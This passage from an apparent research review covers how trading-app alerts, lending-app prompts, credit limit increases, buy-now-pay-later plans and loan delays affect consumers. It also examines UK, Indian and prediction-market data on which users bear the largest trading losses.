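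In the first hour, users who got the alert clicked on stocks about 3% more than those who didn't, and the effect was stronger for stocks they owned or had on a watchlist. The two groups had not differed in the 24 hours before the alert, as one would expect if the failures were random. After the first hour, there was again no clear difference on average.

These preliminary results cover only how much people looked up stocks, not whether they traded more or lost money. More attention may not lead to more trading because, as Chen points out, someone who reads an alert may decide that the price already reflects the news and not trade the stock. The results are some of the only field evidence on personalised alerts, and there seem to be no published field studies of AI-written alerts.

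### Why more trading usually lowers returns

Trading does not make investors richer as a group, because every buyer needs a seller, and the costs of trading make them poorer. The classic study is Barber and Odean's *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), which Arnold and colleagues cite on this point. Among 66,465 households at a US discount broker between 1991 and 1996, those that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. Before costs, frequent and infrequent traders earned about the same returns.

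Trading is much cheaper now that commissions have fallen from about $10 a trade to zero (Tierney, 2023, *Ensuring Digital Engagement Practices Responsibly Expand Investment Opportunity*). At $10 a trade, buying and then selling $1,000 of shares cost $20 in commissions alone. Today, if buyers bid $50.00 for a share and sellers ask $50.04, the same two trades cost about 80 cents. The CFD broker that Arnold and colleagues studied charged 0.24% each time a customer closed a position, or $2.40 on $1,000. At that rate, someone who opened and closed an unleveraged $1,000 position every week would pay about $125 a year, an eighth of the stake.

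The Evidence-Based Investor reports that individual investors lose more from trading than costs alone can explain. They may buy at a price that herding has pushed up, or trade with professionals who know more than they do. These losses remain even when a broker charges nothing. One extra trade after an alert will rarely matter much, but a user who trades after several alerts a week pays trading costs each time and has more chances to choose badly.

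### When an alert helps

Alerts can save people the trouble of watching the market, which is the reason Robinhood gave when it introduced its own in 2016. They are most useful to someone who has already decided what to do at a certain price. Moss notes that brokers such as Fidelity and Vanguard let customers set an alert for any stock at any price. Robinhood's price alerts were on by default and used the same thresholds for everyone, so they could not reflect a customer's own plan.

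In the experiment by Chapkovski and colleagues, alerts about price trends helped people with accurate beliefs learn, but reinforced the mistakes of people with wrong ones. The Irish Times (2023) reports a study with a similar pattern, in which price alerts made investors overconfident and led them to trade too much and at bad times. The effect was stronger among people who knew little about investing, because the alerts made them feel better informed than they were.

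An alert about real news can also mislead, depending on how the app presents it. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment by Clor-Proell, Guggenmos and Rennekamp in which people read a company's good news in an app. When the app gave them the news in small pieces and sent push notifications, they tended to overreact, and those with a strong fear of missing out overreacted most. The notifications probably led them to take in each item separately as it arrived, instead of considering the news as a whole.

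The information users see after opening an alert can also affect how they trade. In January 2017, Robinhood began showing a simple chart of each company's actual and expected earnings. Moss found that from then on, customers' trades after an alert were related to how good or bad the earnings looked on the chart. He considers this a benefit, since small investors often ignore earnings. Good earnings made customers less inclined to sell after a price rise, as one might expect, but also less inclined to buy after a fall.

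Messages can also be used to teach financial skills, as Iannotta, Hartinger and Agasisti (2026) did with pop-ups in a simulated trading app in *Pop-ups Pay Off*. Participants made better portfolio decisions afterwards, while their stated willingness to take risks stayed the same. The researchers conclude that the pop-ups helped people apply what they knew about finance.

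## Prompts to borrow in lending apps

A user who taps a notification from a lending app can be in debt within minutes. The app may show that a $100 loan is ready, with the amount already filled in and a button to accept it. Software decides whether to lend, so nobody at the lender asks what the money is for. A loan this fast can help someone who has to buy medicine that day, but the prompt can also lead people to borrow on impulse or to borrow more than they meant to.

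*Positive Friction* (Rice, Venkatesan and Mazer, 2025) lists biases that lending app designs may act on. People give too much weight to having money now and too little to repaying it later, which economists call present bias. They treat the first number they see as a guide to how much to borrow and tend to accept whatever the app has preselected. They can also be too confident that they will repay, especially when they have several small loans at once.

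### Offers and reminders

A lender that has already scored its customers can send them a message beginning "You qualify for". Customers may feel that they already have the credit and would lose it by ignoring the offer, and a deadline can strengthen that feeling. Another offer after they repay can turn borrowing into a habit. The lender gets a new loan just by sending a message, and some customers learn about credit they were already looking for.

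The closest public evidence on such messages comes from Malawi. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, studied loans that the phone company Airtel offers through its mobile money accounts, which people use to store and send cash. Most eligible customers could borrow only about $1.40 at first. They paid a 10% fee and had 15 days to repay. In July 2019 Airtel messaged eligible customers that the loans were available again. Customers took out more than 2,000 loans that day and nearly 1,000 the next, compared with the usual 1,000 or so a week.

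These borrowers repaid less often than others, and the lender got back less than it had lent them. There was no control group, but the surge was so large and sudden that the campaign almost certainly caused most of it. Some people evidently responded to the message even though they couldn't repay.

A reminder had much less effect in a randomised trial with the same lender. The researchers divided 26,467 newly eligible customers into four groups. One group got an automated three-minute call that mentioned the loans but gave no details. The call had no clear effect on borrowing over the next nine months. Only about half of the group took the call, and it came at least a week after Airtel's campaign, so many customers may already have known about the loans.

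A second group got a 15-minute lesson on fees, late payment and alternatives such as savings. It taught people more about the loans but also made them keener to borrow. The share who took out a loan rose by 1.9 percentage points, from about 40%, and the share who defaulted at least once rose by 1.6 points, from 19.7%. About 65% of those who completed the lesson said it made the loans seem cheaper than they had thought. The lesson also understated the late fee, because Airtel's published terms gave 2.5% but the lender charged 12.5%. Brailovskaya and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, since most people had not known there was a late fee.

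Published trials of how loan messages are worded, timed or personalised are hard to find. Lenders may know more, because they can run their own tests. A Nigerian lender that collaborated on *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) frequently ran A/B tests in its ordinary business.

### Higher credit limits

A lending app may raise a customer's credit limit without being asked. The extra credit gives them something to fall back on if they lose their job. It can also tempt people who find it hard to stop spending, and some may take the new limit as a sign of how much they can afford to owe. The lender earns interest on any extra debt without having to find a new customer.

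Most of the evidence concerns credit cards. *More Credit, More Debt* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026) uses account records covering more than 70% of the US card market. About 12% of cards get a higher limit each year, which adds about $160 billion of available credit. Banks initiate about 80% of these increases. Customers with poor credit start with a low limit that the bank raises as it sees how they use the card. For people with credit scores below 600, the average limit rises from $700 to $2,700 in five years.

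When banks raise credit limits, they tend to choose customers who are already in debt. Each quarter, they raised the limit on almost 4% of accounts that carried a balance from month to month, compared with 2% of accounts that customers paid off in full. Increases that customers had requested were equally common in both groups, so the gap comes from the banks' own choices. Other things equal, customers whose interest-bearing debt took up 30% to 70% of their limit were the most likely to get an increase. Being in that range raised a customer's chances about as much as a credit score 60 points higher.

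*Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (2026), a set of slides on the same research, also compares lenders by how often their annual reports mention AI and machine learning. Higher limits account for a larger share of interest-bearing debt at lenders that mention these technologies more often. This is only a correlation, and mentions in an annual report are a crude measure of what a lender's software does.

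After banks raised customers' credit limits, those customers' debt grew by about 30% of the extra credit, so someone whose limit rose by $1,000 would owe about $300 more. But the banks chose who got the increases, and some of those people might have borrowed more anyway.

Aydin (2022), in *Consumption Response to Credit Expansions*, solved this problem with a randomised trial at a Turkish bank. The bank had approved 45,307 customers for an automatic credit limit increase but withheld it from a random subset. Aydin reports an average increase of $1,600, or 145% of a month's income. Customers borrowed and spent 11 cents of each extra dollar of credit in the first three months and 28 cents by the third year, or about $450 on the average increase.

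People who were nowhere near their old limit also borrowed more, as did people with savings. Aydin thinks this is more likely to reflect caution than a lack of self-control. People keep some savings or unused credit for emergencies, and a higher limit lets them spend more and still have enough in reserve. The trial provides little evidence about the riskiest borrowers. Before it began, according to Aydin, the bank weighed the extra revenue from a higher limit against the risk of default, then excluded people with poor risk scores or a record of missed payments.

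### Suggested loan amounts

Some apps preselect the largest loan a customer can take, so someone who needs $40 might have to reduce the amount from $100. Anchoring and the tendency to keep a preselected option both make the larger loan more likely, which earns the lender more if the customer repays. A high maximum is still useful to someone who needs the full amount.

No trial of preselected amounts seems to have been published, but Björkegren and colleagues tested the effect of the amount offered. The Nigerian lender randomly set each new customer's first loan limit between about $3 and $36. For each extra dollar offered, people borrowed $1.24 more over about the next three months, counting repeat loans. Larger offers did not make people more likely to borrow at all, and they had no significant effect on well-being.

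Larger loans may be riskier for newcomers. Carlson's *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets* (2018) studies a digital lender in Africa, using sharp cutoffs in the lender's rules to compare similar borrowers who got loans of different sizes. New customers defaulted more often when their first loan was larger, while repeat customers defaulted less often when their loan was larger than their last one. One explanation is that the lender already knew which customers repaid, and that those customers had more to lose if it cut them off.

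### Instant payout

Speed makes a loan more useful in an emergency but gives people less time to reconsider. Speed also helps a lender compete for customers. *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, by Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, studied a Mexican lender whose website told visitors they could get a loan in "minutes". The company lent $75 to $150 for 7 to 30 days at annual rates of up to 479%, and about 27% of its loans went unpaid.

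In practice, people often waited hours for their money. Loan applications came in all day, but an employee sent approved loans to the bank in batches, two to four times a day at irregular times. Someone who just missed one batch waited for the next. Customers did not know about the batches, so who waited longer was largely random.

The researchers inferred the cutoff for each batch from the payment records and compared people who applied shortly before and after it. They left out anyone who applied in the first 20 minutes after a cutoff, since some of these people had probably missed the batch because their applications took longer to check. That left 11,512 loans. Just missing a batch added about 10 hours to the wait, roughly doubling it. It also raised the share of loans repaid by 5.6 percentage points, a 21% fall in defaults.

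Too few customers changed their minds about borrowing during the delay to explain the result. They turned down only 557 approved loans before the money arrived, equal to 2.5% of the loans paid out. Those who took the loan may have used the time to plan how to spend and repay it. The delay had more effect on afternoon applications, which were more likely to wait overnight, so some people may have talked the loan over at home. Others may no longer have needed the money and left it unused. Less encouragingly, some may have borrowed from another lender while they waited and later used that money to repay.

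The delay therefore reduced defaults, but it may not have left borrowers better off. The lender probably gained, because customers who waited longer repaid more and were no less likely to borrow again. In the 2023 version of the paper, Burlando and colleagues suggest that slowing some loans could help both borrowers and lenders. Lenders might still hesitate, because everyone in the study had applied without knowing how long the wait would be, and a lender that advertised a one-day wait could lose applicants to a faster rival.

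Rice and colleagues tried a different way of slowing people down. Between February and December 2024, some applicants to Pezesha, a Kenyan lender to small businesses, had to answer three questions about their loan's cost and due date. First-time borrowers who saw the quiz were 10% more likely to repay on time, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had wanted at least 857 people in each group but could not recruit enough.

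### Instalments at the checkout

A buy now, pay later (BNPL) plan may split the price of a $200 jacket into four payments of $50, one today and then one every two weeks. This can help someone spread the cost of a large purchase. It can also draw the shopper's attention to the $50 and away from the $200 total or the instalments they already owe on other purchases.

deHaan, Lourie and colleagues (2022), in *Buy Now Pay (Pain?) Later*, explain why shops pay for this, typically with a commission of around 6%. They cite estimates that BNPL raises the share of shoppers who complete a purchase by 20% to 30% and the size of the average purchase by 18% to 50%. Late fees bring in much less. At Afterpay, a large provider, they made up about 9.5% of net revenue in 2021.

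A missed instalment can cost the customer far more than the BNPL firm earns from it. Most firms collect repayments automatically from the customer's bank account. If the account doesn't have enough money in it, the customer may owe a late fee of about $7 to the BNPL firm and an overdraft fee of about $35 to the bank, a total of about $42 on a $50 instalment.

Using bank and card transactions from 10.6 million US consumers between 2015 and 2021, deHaan and colleagues matched 572,475 new users of buy now, pay later (BNPL) with non-users in the same state whose overdrafts and card charges had followed similar trends. In the year after their first BNPL purchase, users' overdraft charges rose by 4.0%, their credit card interest by 1.1% and their card late fees by 2.3%, all relative to non-users.

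Losing a job could lead someone both to start using BNPL and to overdraw their account. The researchers therefore relied on differences in how often people come across BNPL. When a shop begins to offer it, regular customers see it more than occasional ones do. The researchers counted how often each person had bought from such shops in the previous year, used that number to predict who would take up BNPL, and tested whether predicted use was followed by more charges. With this method, the estimated rise was 8.9% in overdraft charges and 8.4% in card late fees.

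This method works only if shopping at those stores does not predict money trouble for reasons other than BNPL. Users' purchases from these stores were steady in the year before they took up BNPL, which suggests they weren't shopping there more because they saw trouble coming. The results were also similar when the researchers used only purchases made more than six months earlier. These checks don't rule out lasting differences between people. Someone who buys a lot of clothes, for example, may be more likely to run into difficulty with or without BNPL.

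The Atlanta Fed's *Consumer Research Finds an Association between BNPL and Overdrafts* (2023) concludes that neither this paper nor a similar one can establish whether BNPL use or the tendency to overdraw comes first. That criticism is fair for the matched comparison but a little harsh for the second method, which makes a causal effect more plausible without proving it. This paper also doesn't measure what people gained from their purchases, or whether the extra charges led to worse outcomes, such as bankruptcy.

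### Tips and express fees

Wage-advance apps often let users choose between a free transfer that takes a few days and an instant one for a fee. The app may then ask for a tip, with an amount already selected. Although the provider does not call either charge interest, a $4 express fee on a ten-day advance of $100 is equivalent to an annual rate of 146%, and adding a $5 tip raises it to about 330%.

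Some users pay the express fee out of impatience, but others have rent due on Tuesday and can't wait for a free transfer that arrives on Thursday. The tip works more like a default, because users in a hurry may leave the suggested amount unchanged. Others may feel they owe something for a favour, or fear that refusing will count against them next time. US authorities have taken some providers to court over how they present these charges.

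These explanations are plausible, but no published randomised trials seem to have tested tip requests or express fees in wage-advance apps. A simple trial would randomly vary the preselected tip, including zero, and record how much people paid and how often they came back.

### Whether small loans help

A prompt to borrow is less worrying if the loan leaves people better off, and several studies suggest that small digital loans can. In the Nigerian trial, the lender automatically approved a random half of 46,937 new applicants, unless it suspected fraud. The other half had to meet the usual credit score. Comparing the two halves shows how access to credit affected people whom the lender would normally have turned down. The loans were expensive, at 15% to 22% a month, and first loans averaged about $15.

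Björkegren and colleagues analysed phone surveys conducted about three months later with 1,618 of the applicants. Automatic approval had raised well-being by 0.28 standard deviations among people with scores too low for a loan, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the improvement came from fewer symptoms of depression. The researchers found no significant change in income, spending or ability to cope with a financial shock, and could rule out large changes in either direction. Only 6% of borrowers said they regretted taking out a loan.

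The gain in well-being is surprisingly large compared with the average gain in mental health of 0.105 standard deviations that Björkegren and colleagues cite for cash programmes, which usually give people much larger amounts. The people who agreed to a survey were a small share of the applicants and may not have been typical. When the researchers called, 46% of the credit was still unpaid, so many people had received the money but had not yet borne the full cost of repaying it.

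In Malawi, Brailovskaya and colleagues compared people whose credit scores were just high enough to qualify for loans with people who just missed out, since the two groups should be almost identical otherwise. Among those just below the cutoff, 55% were satisfied with their finances, and qualifying raised this by 12 percentage points. Debts, savings and a broader index of financial security did not change significantly, although the estimates for debts and savings were imprecise. Qualifying increased borrowing by only about $2 on average over nine months, so a large effect in either direction would have been surprising.

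Two studies from Kenya also found benefits from digital loans. In one, summarised by Björkegren and colleagues, households that narrowly qualified for a mobile loan were 6 percentage points less likely to cut spending after a setback such as an illness. The other, *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2025), used data from the lender Tala and found that loans had a positive effect on people's finances overall. It compared 5,023 people whom Tala had first rejected and then approved at random with 4,352 whom it had declined outright, according to Zawya's *Digital credit improves Kenyans financial health despite shortfalls*.

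Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, a review of the research, also reports modest gains in well-being for the average customer. These gains are good evidence that app loans aren't always harmful. But the average loan was under $3 in half of the studies covered, so the findings are weak evidence about how borrowing affects someone in a richer country who owes several hundred dollars to four different apps. Björkegren and colleagues similarly caution that their own trial covered new customers over a short period, so it can't show what happens to people who keep borrowing.

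### What an average can hide

Suppose a lender approves 100 more people for a $50 loan. Eighty of them avoid a $10 penalty on an overdue bill, a total gain of $800. The other 20 each pay $40 in late fees and overdraft charges, a total loss of $800. The average effect is zero, so researchers who measured only the average would conclude that the loans did nothing.

Borrowers do differ by about this much in how they respond to credit. *Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions?*, a study of US credit cards by Agarwal and colleagues, found that each extra dollar of credit limit raised borrowing by 59 cents among people with the lowest credit scores and had no effect among those with the highest.

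To find such differences, researchers need to know which groups to compare and have a lot of data. If they split a sample into two equal halves, the estimated difference in effect between the halves has about twice the margin of error of the overall estimate. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many people. A trial just big enough to measure an average effect is usually too small to show who gained and who lost, especially if the people who lost are a small minority.

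Most of the main studies did look for some differences:

| Study | Differences between borrowers |
|---|---|
| Björkegren and colleagues (Nigeria) | Well-being seemed to rise more among unemployed people and those with low credit scores, but most of the differences were not significant |
| Brailovskaya and colleagues (Malawi) | Access to loans had similar effects on men and women, slightly stronger among women |
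| Chen and colleagues (Kenya) | Benefits were larger for people without access to formal credit and for business loans |
| Burlando and colleagues (Mexico) | A delay raised repayment by 14.2 percentage points among people with good credit scores and by 3.3 among others |
| Aydin (Turkey) | Borrowing rose even among people far from their limit or with savings |
| deHaan and colleagues (US) | Heavy users of BNPL had larger increases in charges |

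The Nigerian result suggests that vulnerable people do not always lose most from easy credit. People without a job or a good credit score may gain more from a small loan because they have fewer alternatives. But the researchers had not planned these comparisons and describe them as speculative.

In Mexico, the delay seems to have helped safer borrowers most. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the difference in its effect between people with good and poor credit scores is barely statistically significant, but this was one of several comparisons. The delay also raised repayment by 18 percentage points among married women and had no clear effect on unmarried women. If the credit score result holds, a waiting period would be least helpful to the people most likely to default.

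The BNPL comparison is harder to interpret because people chose how much to use BNPL. Heavy use may have caused more charges, or people already in financial difficulty may have used it more.

Bord and colleagues accounted for these differences with a model of two kinds of customer, one of which struggles with self-control. They simulated a ban on raising the limits of people who had been in debt for more than 12 months. Customers with poor self-control gained a lot, and the others lost slightly because they had less credit to fall back on. According to data that the Federal Reserve published with the study, the overall gain was equivalent to about 1.1% more consumption. That figure depends on the model's assumptions about how many people have poor self-control and how badly it affects them, so the result is stronger evidence that such a rule could help than of how much it would help.

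### How far default restrains lenders

Airtel's campaign in Malawi shows how the cost of unpaid loans can restrain a lender. The extra loans lost money, so a lender that noticed would have a reason not to repeat the campaign. Banks' decisions about credit card limits are consistent with this restraint. Banks were most likely to raise limits for people with moderate debts, who pay interest but still have room to borrow, and less likely to raise them for people close to their limit.

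The restraint is weaker when fees are high. The Malawian lender charged 10% for a loan, another 12.5% if the customer had not repaid after 15 days, and a further 10% after 30 days. On a $10 loan, a punctual customer pays $1 in fees, so the lender would need ten punctual loans to cover one default. A customer who repays after 30 days pays $3.25 in fees. If that customer repays four loans this late and never repays the fifth, the lender has earned $13 in fees and lost $10, so it is still $3 ahead before its other costs.

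Customers there repaid only 38% of loans in full and on time, and another 47% in full but late. They repaid 4% only in part and 11% not at all. Even so, the lender got back about 105% of what it had lent. Some late fees came from inattention. The lender recovered about a fifth of the late loans within a day of the deadline, when it automatically took the money from the customer's account and added the fee.

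Customers who paid late but eventually repaid were the most profitable. Brailovskaya and colleagues suspect that the original credit score predicted only whether people would repay, and they expect future scores to take late fees into account. A lender could then look for people who struggle to repay but eventually do. In Malawi, the people who paid the most in late fees tended to be younger and better educated, not the poorest. The sums were small, but the same incentive could do more harm with larger loans.

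Repeat borrowing also makes a customer more valuable to the lender. The Nigerian lender gradually offered larger loans to people who repaid and refused further loans to people who defaulted. This rewards reliable customers, but it also gives someone who is short of money a strong reason to repay the app first and leave another bill unpaid, or to repay one loan and take out the next soon afterwards.

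BNPL firms can likewise avoid some of the losses from their customers' difficulties. They earn commissions from shops, collect automatically from customers' accounts, and cut off credit quickly after a missed payment. deHaan and colleagues suggest this is partly why these firms can lend to people whom credit card companies turn away.

Fear of default can also make lenders too cautious. The people who seemed to benefit in the Nigerian trial were those the lender would normally have rejected. A credit score estimates whether a loan will be profitable for the lender, but a loan can be unprofitable for the lender and good for the borrower, or the reverse.

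## Which users lose the most

Losses can be common without being concentrated, as when 90 users in 100 lose $10 each. If one user loses $10,000 and the rest break even, losses are concentrated, but that user may be rich enough to absorb the loss. Losses do the most harm when the largest ones, relative to what people can afford, fall on users who are already short of money. To find out whether this happens, researchers need data on users' incomes, debts, and trades, and few datasets contain all three.

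### British trading accounts and credit files

*Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025) linked records from several of the UK's largest trading apps to customers' credit files. The FCA, where several of the researchers worked, published the study. The credit files include debts, missed payments and money flowing into current accounts, which the researchers used to estimate after-tax income. The trading records cover seven months in total, split into three periods between November 2021 and November 2022. The researchers excluded anyone who never held more than £100 during those months, which left 176,159 investors, and found credit files for 106,961 of them.

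They then sorted the apps by how many engagement features each had, such as leaderboards, notifications and preset amounts for investing or leverage. This is a crude measure, because it counts a leaderboard the same as a high default leverage and ignores how heavily an app relies on either.

| | Low (0 or 1 feature) | Medium (2 to 4) | High (5 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 40 | 33 | 34 |
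| Median income after tax | £43,839 | £34,596 | £33,654 |
| Median peak portfolio | £13,348 | £852 | £1,255 |
| Median trades per month | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Portfolios with a single asset (funds excluded) | 8.7% | 8.5% | 13.1% |
| Users with a large loss | 7% | 4% | 10% |

(In their summary, the researchers say that single-asset portfolios were more common on low-feature apps, but their detailed results show the opposite.)

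A large loss here means that a user lost more than 2% of their income over the seven months on sales made in that period. For someone on the sample's median income, that is £426. After allowing for age, sex and the age of the account, the researchers found that users of high-feature apps were 4.8 percentage points more likely to have a large loss than users of low-feature apps. But users of medium-feature apps were 1.6 points less likely to have one, so the likelihood did not rise steadily with the number of features.

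Portfolio size probably explains part of this. A user with the median income and portfolio for low-feature apps would have a large loss after losing about 4% of their investments. The equivalent user of a medium-feature app would have to lose almost half. The measure is a reasonable guide to how much a loss hurts, but it makes the small portfolios on medium-feature apps look safer than they were. Losses on investments that users still held were worst on medium-feature apps, possibly because many of those accounts were new and their owners had bought shortly before prices fell.

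### How much crypto and CFDs explain

Only high-feature apps in the sample sold cryptocurrencies and contracts for difference (CFDs). Both are risky, and crypto prices fell steeply during the study. When Gathergood and colleagues also controlled for whether each person had used these products, most of the difference between high- and low-feature apps disappeared. The gap in the chance of a large loss shrank from 4.8 percentage points to 0.8, and the gap in realised returns (gains and losses on investments people have sold) fell from 1.3% of income to almost nothing. CFD users were 10 percentage points more likely than other people to have a large loss.

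This result has two possible explanations. Leaderboards and notifications may lead people to try CFDs, in which case controlling for CFD use hides some of the features' harm. Alternatively, people who want to trade CFDs may choose the apps that sell them, and would lose just as much on an app without leaderboards. The researchers could not tell which explanation was correct. The FCA likewise says that the research does not directly link the features to financial losses.

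The difference in activity was more robust. On high-feature apps, 16% of users averaged at least ten trades a month, compared with 1.2% on low-feature apps. Excluding CFD traders, the figure for high-feature apps was still 7.4%. But self-selection could explain this difference too.

Firms could have helped settle the question with A/B tests. The researchers asked them for any tests of how these features affected customers' trading and returns, but none of the firms had run one by the end of 2022.

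### Signs of problematic trading

Gathergood and colleagues also built an index of potentially problematic engagement, their term for erratic, excessive or otherwise worrying trading. They based it on research that looks for signs of problem gambling in gamblers' account records. An investor gets one point for each of these:

- trading more than once a day on average
- replacing the whole portfolio at least seven times in the seven months
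- opening and closing a position on the same day, at least once
- trading between 11pm and 6am more than once every five nights on average
- making more than one manual deposit a week on average
- depositing and withdrawing money on the same day, at least once
- never holding more than one asset, not counting funds
- having more than £100 invested while at least 90 days behind on a debt

Some of these are much more serious than others. An investor gets a point for a single day trade in seven months, and 16% of investors got that point. The researchers therefore treated one or two points as a low score, three or four as moderate, and five or more as high.

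Only 3.0% of investors had a moderate score and 0.35% a high one, which is roughly 600 people. Nearly all the high scorers used high-feature apps, and most of them traded CFDs. One in four CFD traders had at least a moderate score. The table compares each group with people who scored zero, after allowing for age, sex and account age.

| Score | Realised returns, as a share of income | Chance of a large loss | Chance of a large loss, also allowing for crypto and CFD use |
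|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 point lower | 8 points higher | 7 points higher |
| 3 or 4 | 9 points lower | 37 points higher | 28 points higher |
| 5 or more | 32 points lower | 64 points higher | 54 points higher |

For someone on the sample's median income, 32% of seven months' income is about £6,800. Most of this difference remains after allowing for crypto and CFDs, unlike the gap between apps, so the products people bought don't fully explain it.

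Part of the pattern comes from how the index works, though. Someone who never sells cannot have a realised loss, and 44% of accounts sold nothing during the study. People who trade constantly realise every gain and loss. This alone would make their results more extreme in both directions, but not worse on average.

Losses can also raise a person's score. When a customer's CFD position loses value, the broker may ask for more money to keep it open, and frequent deposits count towards the index. Someone trying to win back a loss may start trading more often or at night. The index is therefore more useful for identifying people who are losing heavily than for explaining why they lose.

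Gathergood and colleagues have not shown that people who score high on their index have a problem resembling a gambling disorder. They had no survey answers to compare with the scores and no reliable records of customers whom apps had excluded for their own protection, both of which researchers often use to check similar measures of gambling. They call the index experimental and say that others could improve it.

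High scorers have the worst results, but they are too few to account for most large losses. On high-feature apps, 0.68% of users had a high score and 10% had a large loss. Even if every high scorer had a large loss, they would make up only about one in 15 of the users with large losses. Their share of the money lost could be much larger, but the researchers do not report it.

### Investors who are behind on their debts

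In the credit files, people already in financial distress made up 5.1% of users of high-feature apps and 7.3% of CFD users, compared with 1.9% of users of low-feature apps. The rate in the general population was 8.4%. Gathergood and colleagues counted people as in distress if they were at least 90 days behind on a debt or bill, had a court judgment against them for debt, or had recently gone bankrupt or had a debt passed to a collector.

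People who invest through apps are less likely than average to be in distress, even on the apps with the most features. The difference between the apps is still large, but the study did not adjust it for age or income, and users of high-feature apps are younger and earn less. The study also could not determine whether the distress began before or after people started using the app.

The figures may also exclude some of the people who lost most. The researchers left out people who never held more than £100 during the study, and 18.2% of that group were in distress. Many of those excluded may have opened an account and never used it. Others may have lost their money or withdrawn it to pay bills before the study began.

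Some people in distress had enough invested to pay off at least part of what they owed. Among users with portfolios worth at least £5,000, 3.2% were in distress on high-feature apps and 0.8% on low-feature apps. But few users of high-feature apps had that much invested. Users who were in distress and had at least £5,000 invested therefore made up a similar share of all users on both types of app, at 0.29% on high-feature apps and 0.33% on low-feature apps.

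Measures of heavy trading were the strongest predictors of losses. Holding a single asset and investing while behind on debts were the only two signs in the index with no significant link to worse returns or large losses. The estimate for people behind on debts is imprecise, so their chance of a large loss could still be about two percentage points higher than other people's.

The British data therefore show that large losses are concentrated among heavy traders, particularly those who use CFDs, but not that these losses fall mainly on people who were already fragile. The account data also don't measure financial literacy, which seemed to matter in the FCA's earlier experiment.

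### Derivatives traders in India

India has much larger and more recent data, from a market where most individual traders lose money. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026) is a study by India's securities regulator, SEBI. It uses client records from the 15 largest brokers, which serve about 90% of individual derivatives traders. Nearly all of these people trade options, which give the buyer the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. If the market doesn't move the right way in time, the option expires worthless. In the year to March 2026, 59% of trading in share-index options took place on the day the options expired.

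In that year, 87.7% of the 7.9 million individual traders lost money after costs, down from 90.9% a year earlier. Before costs, 82.1% lost money, so fees and taxes were not the main cause. Trading for longer does not seem to help. Over the five years to March 2026, 95.6% of traders lost money overall. In the latest year, regular traders were as likely to lose money as newcomers, and on average they lost more than twice as much.

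Losses in this market are common, but relatively few people account for most of the money lost. About 41% of losing traders lost less than ₹10,000. The 188,000 people who lost more than ₹1 million each were 2.4% of all traders, and they accounted for 49% of losing traders' total losses.

Lower-income traders bore a disproportionate share of losses relative to how much they traded, but not relative to their number. Brokers had a declared income for 4.4 million of the traders, and 73% of these people earned less than ₹500,000 a year. This group accounted for 43% of trading and 53% of losses. Within it, 88% of traders lost money, compared with 81% of those earning more than ₹10 million.

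The groups differ most clearly in how much they lost relative to income. The lower-income traders lost ₹103,000 on average, which is at least a fifth of a year's income for anyone in the group. Traders earning more than ₹10 million lost ₹508,000 on average, but that was at most 5% of their income. A few very large losses pull up both averages, so the typical person in each group lost much less. Declared incomes may also be out of date. Even so, the gap is wide enough that this is some of the best evidence that trading losses fall most heavily on people who can least afford them.

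Patankar and Rath also looked at how much each trader held in shares and share funds. Over the two years to March 2026, people with less than ₹100,000 in such holdings were 78% of traders and accounted for 70% of losses. Those among them who traded very heavily were 13% of all traders and accounted for 52% of all losses. These figures are harder to interpret because the researchers measured holdings at the end of March, so someone who had sold shares to cover losses during the year would appear to have had little all along. The figures also leave out bank savings and property.

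In the Indian study, Patankar and Rath mention mobile trading platforms as one reason so many people took up derivatives, along with a long rise in share prices, lower costs and contracts that expire every week. They did not compare apps or test any features, so the study offers little evidence about app design.

### Event contracts

Event contracts have become a sizeable business for Robinhood, but most public figures on who loses money come from two specialist markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. A contract pays a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders bet against each other, so before fees one trader's gain is another's loss.

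The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* estimates that ordinary users of Kalshi lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026. The figure covers "takers", who accept prices offered by other traders, called "makers". Treating takers as ordinary users is a reasonable shortcut, but some takers are professional firms, and some amateurs are makers.

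*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), a study of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, found that prices were informative but showed a favourite–longshot bias, which means that bets on unlikely outcomes tend to be poor value. For example, if a contract costs $0.05 and pays $1 for an event that happens only three times in 100, the buyer loses 40% of the stake on average.

Most users lose money, but usually not much. According to *WSJ Investigation*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal, more than 70% of Polymarket users lose money. The typical user loses between $1 and $100, while the worst-performing tenth lose an average of $4,000. Kalshi's own estimate for one month was 2.9 losing users for every winner, or about 74% of users losing. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* reports that nearly twice as many Polymarket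 accounts had lost at least $1,000 since the start of 2025 as had gained that much.

Profits are even more concentrated. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analysed 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* Among users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders tended to be makers, who post offers, while unsuccessful traders tended to be takers, who accept them.

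Finance Magnates' *Only $500K+ Traders Make Money on Prediction Markets, Report Finds* gives returns by trading volume, using data from the company Juice Reel for July 2025 to March 2026. The median prediction market user lost 8%, compared with 5% for users of ordinary sports betting sites. People who traded more than $500,000 had a median gain of 2.6%, while the smallest accounts lost up to 26.8%. That pattern is worrying, but someone with a small account isn't necessarily poor, since a well-paid professional might bet $50 for fun and a person in debt might bet $5,000.

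None of these figures includes users' incomes or debts. They are good evidence that losses on event contracts are common and fairly good evidence that a minority bears most of them, but they can't show whether that minority is financially fragile. Some of the Polymarket figures count digital wallets instead of people, and one person can have several.

### CFD accounts

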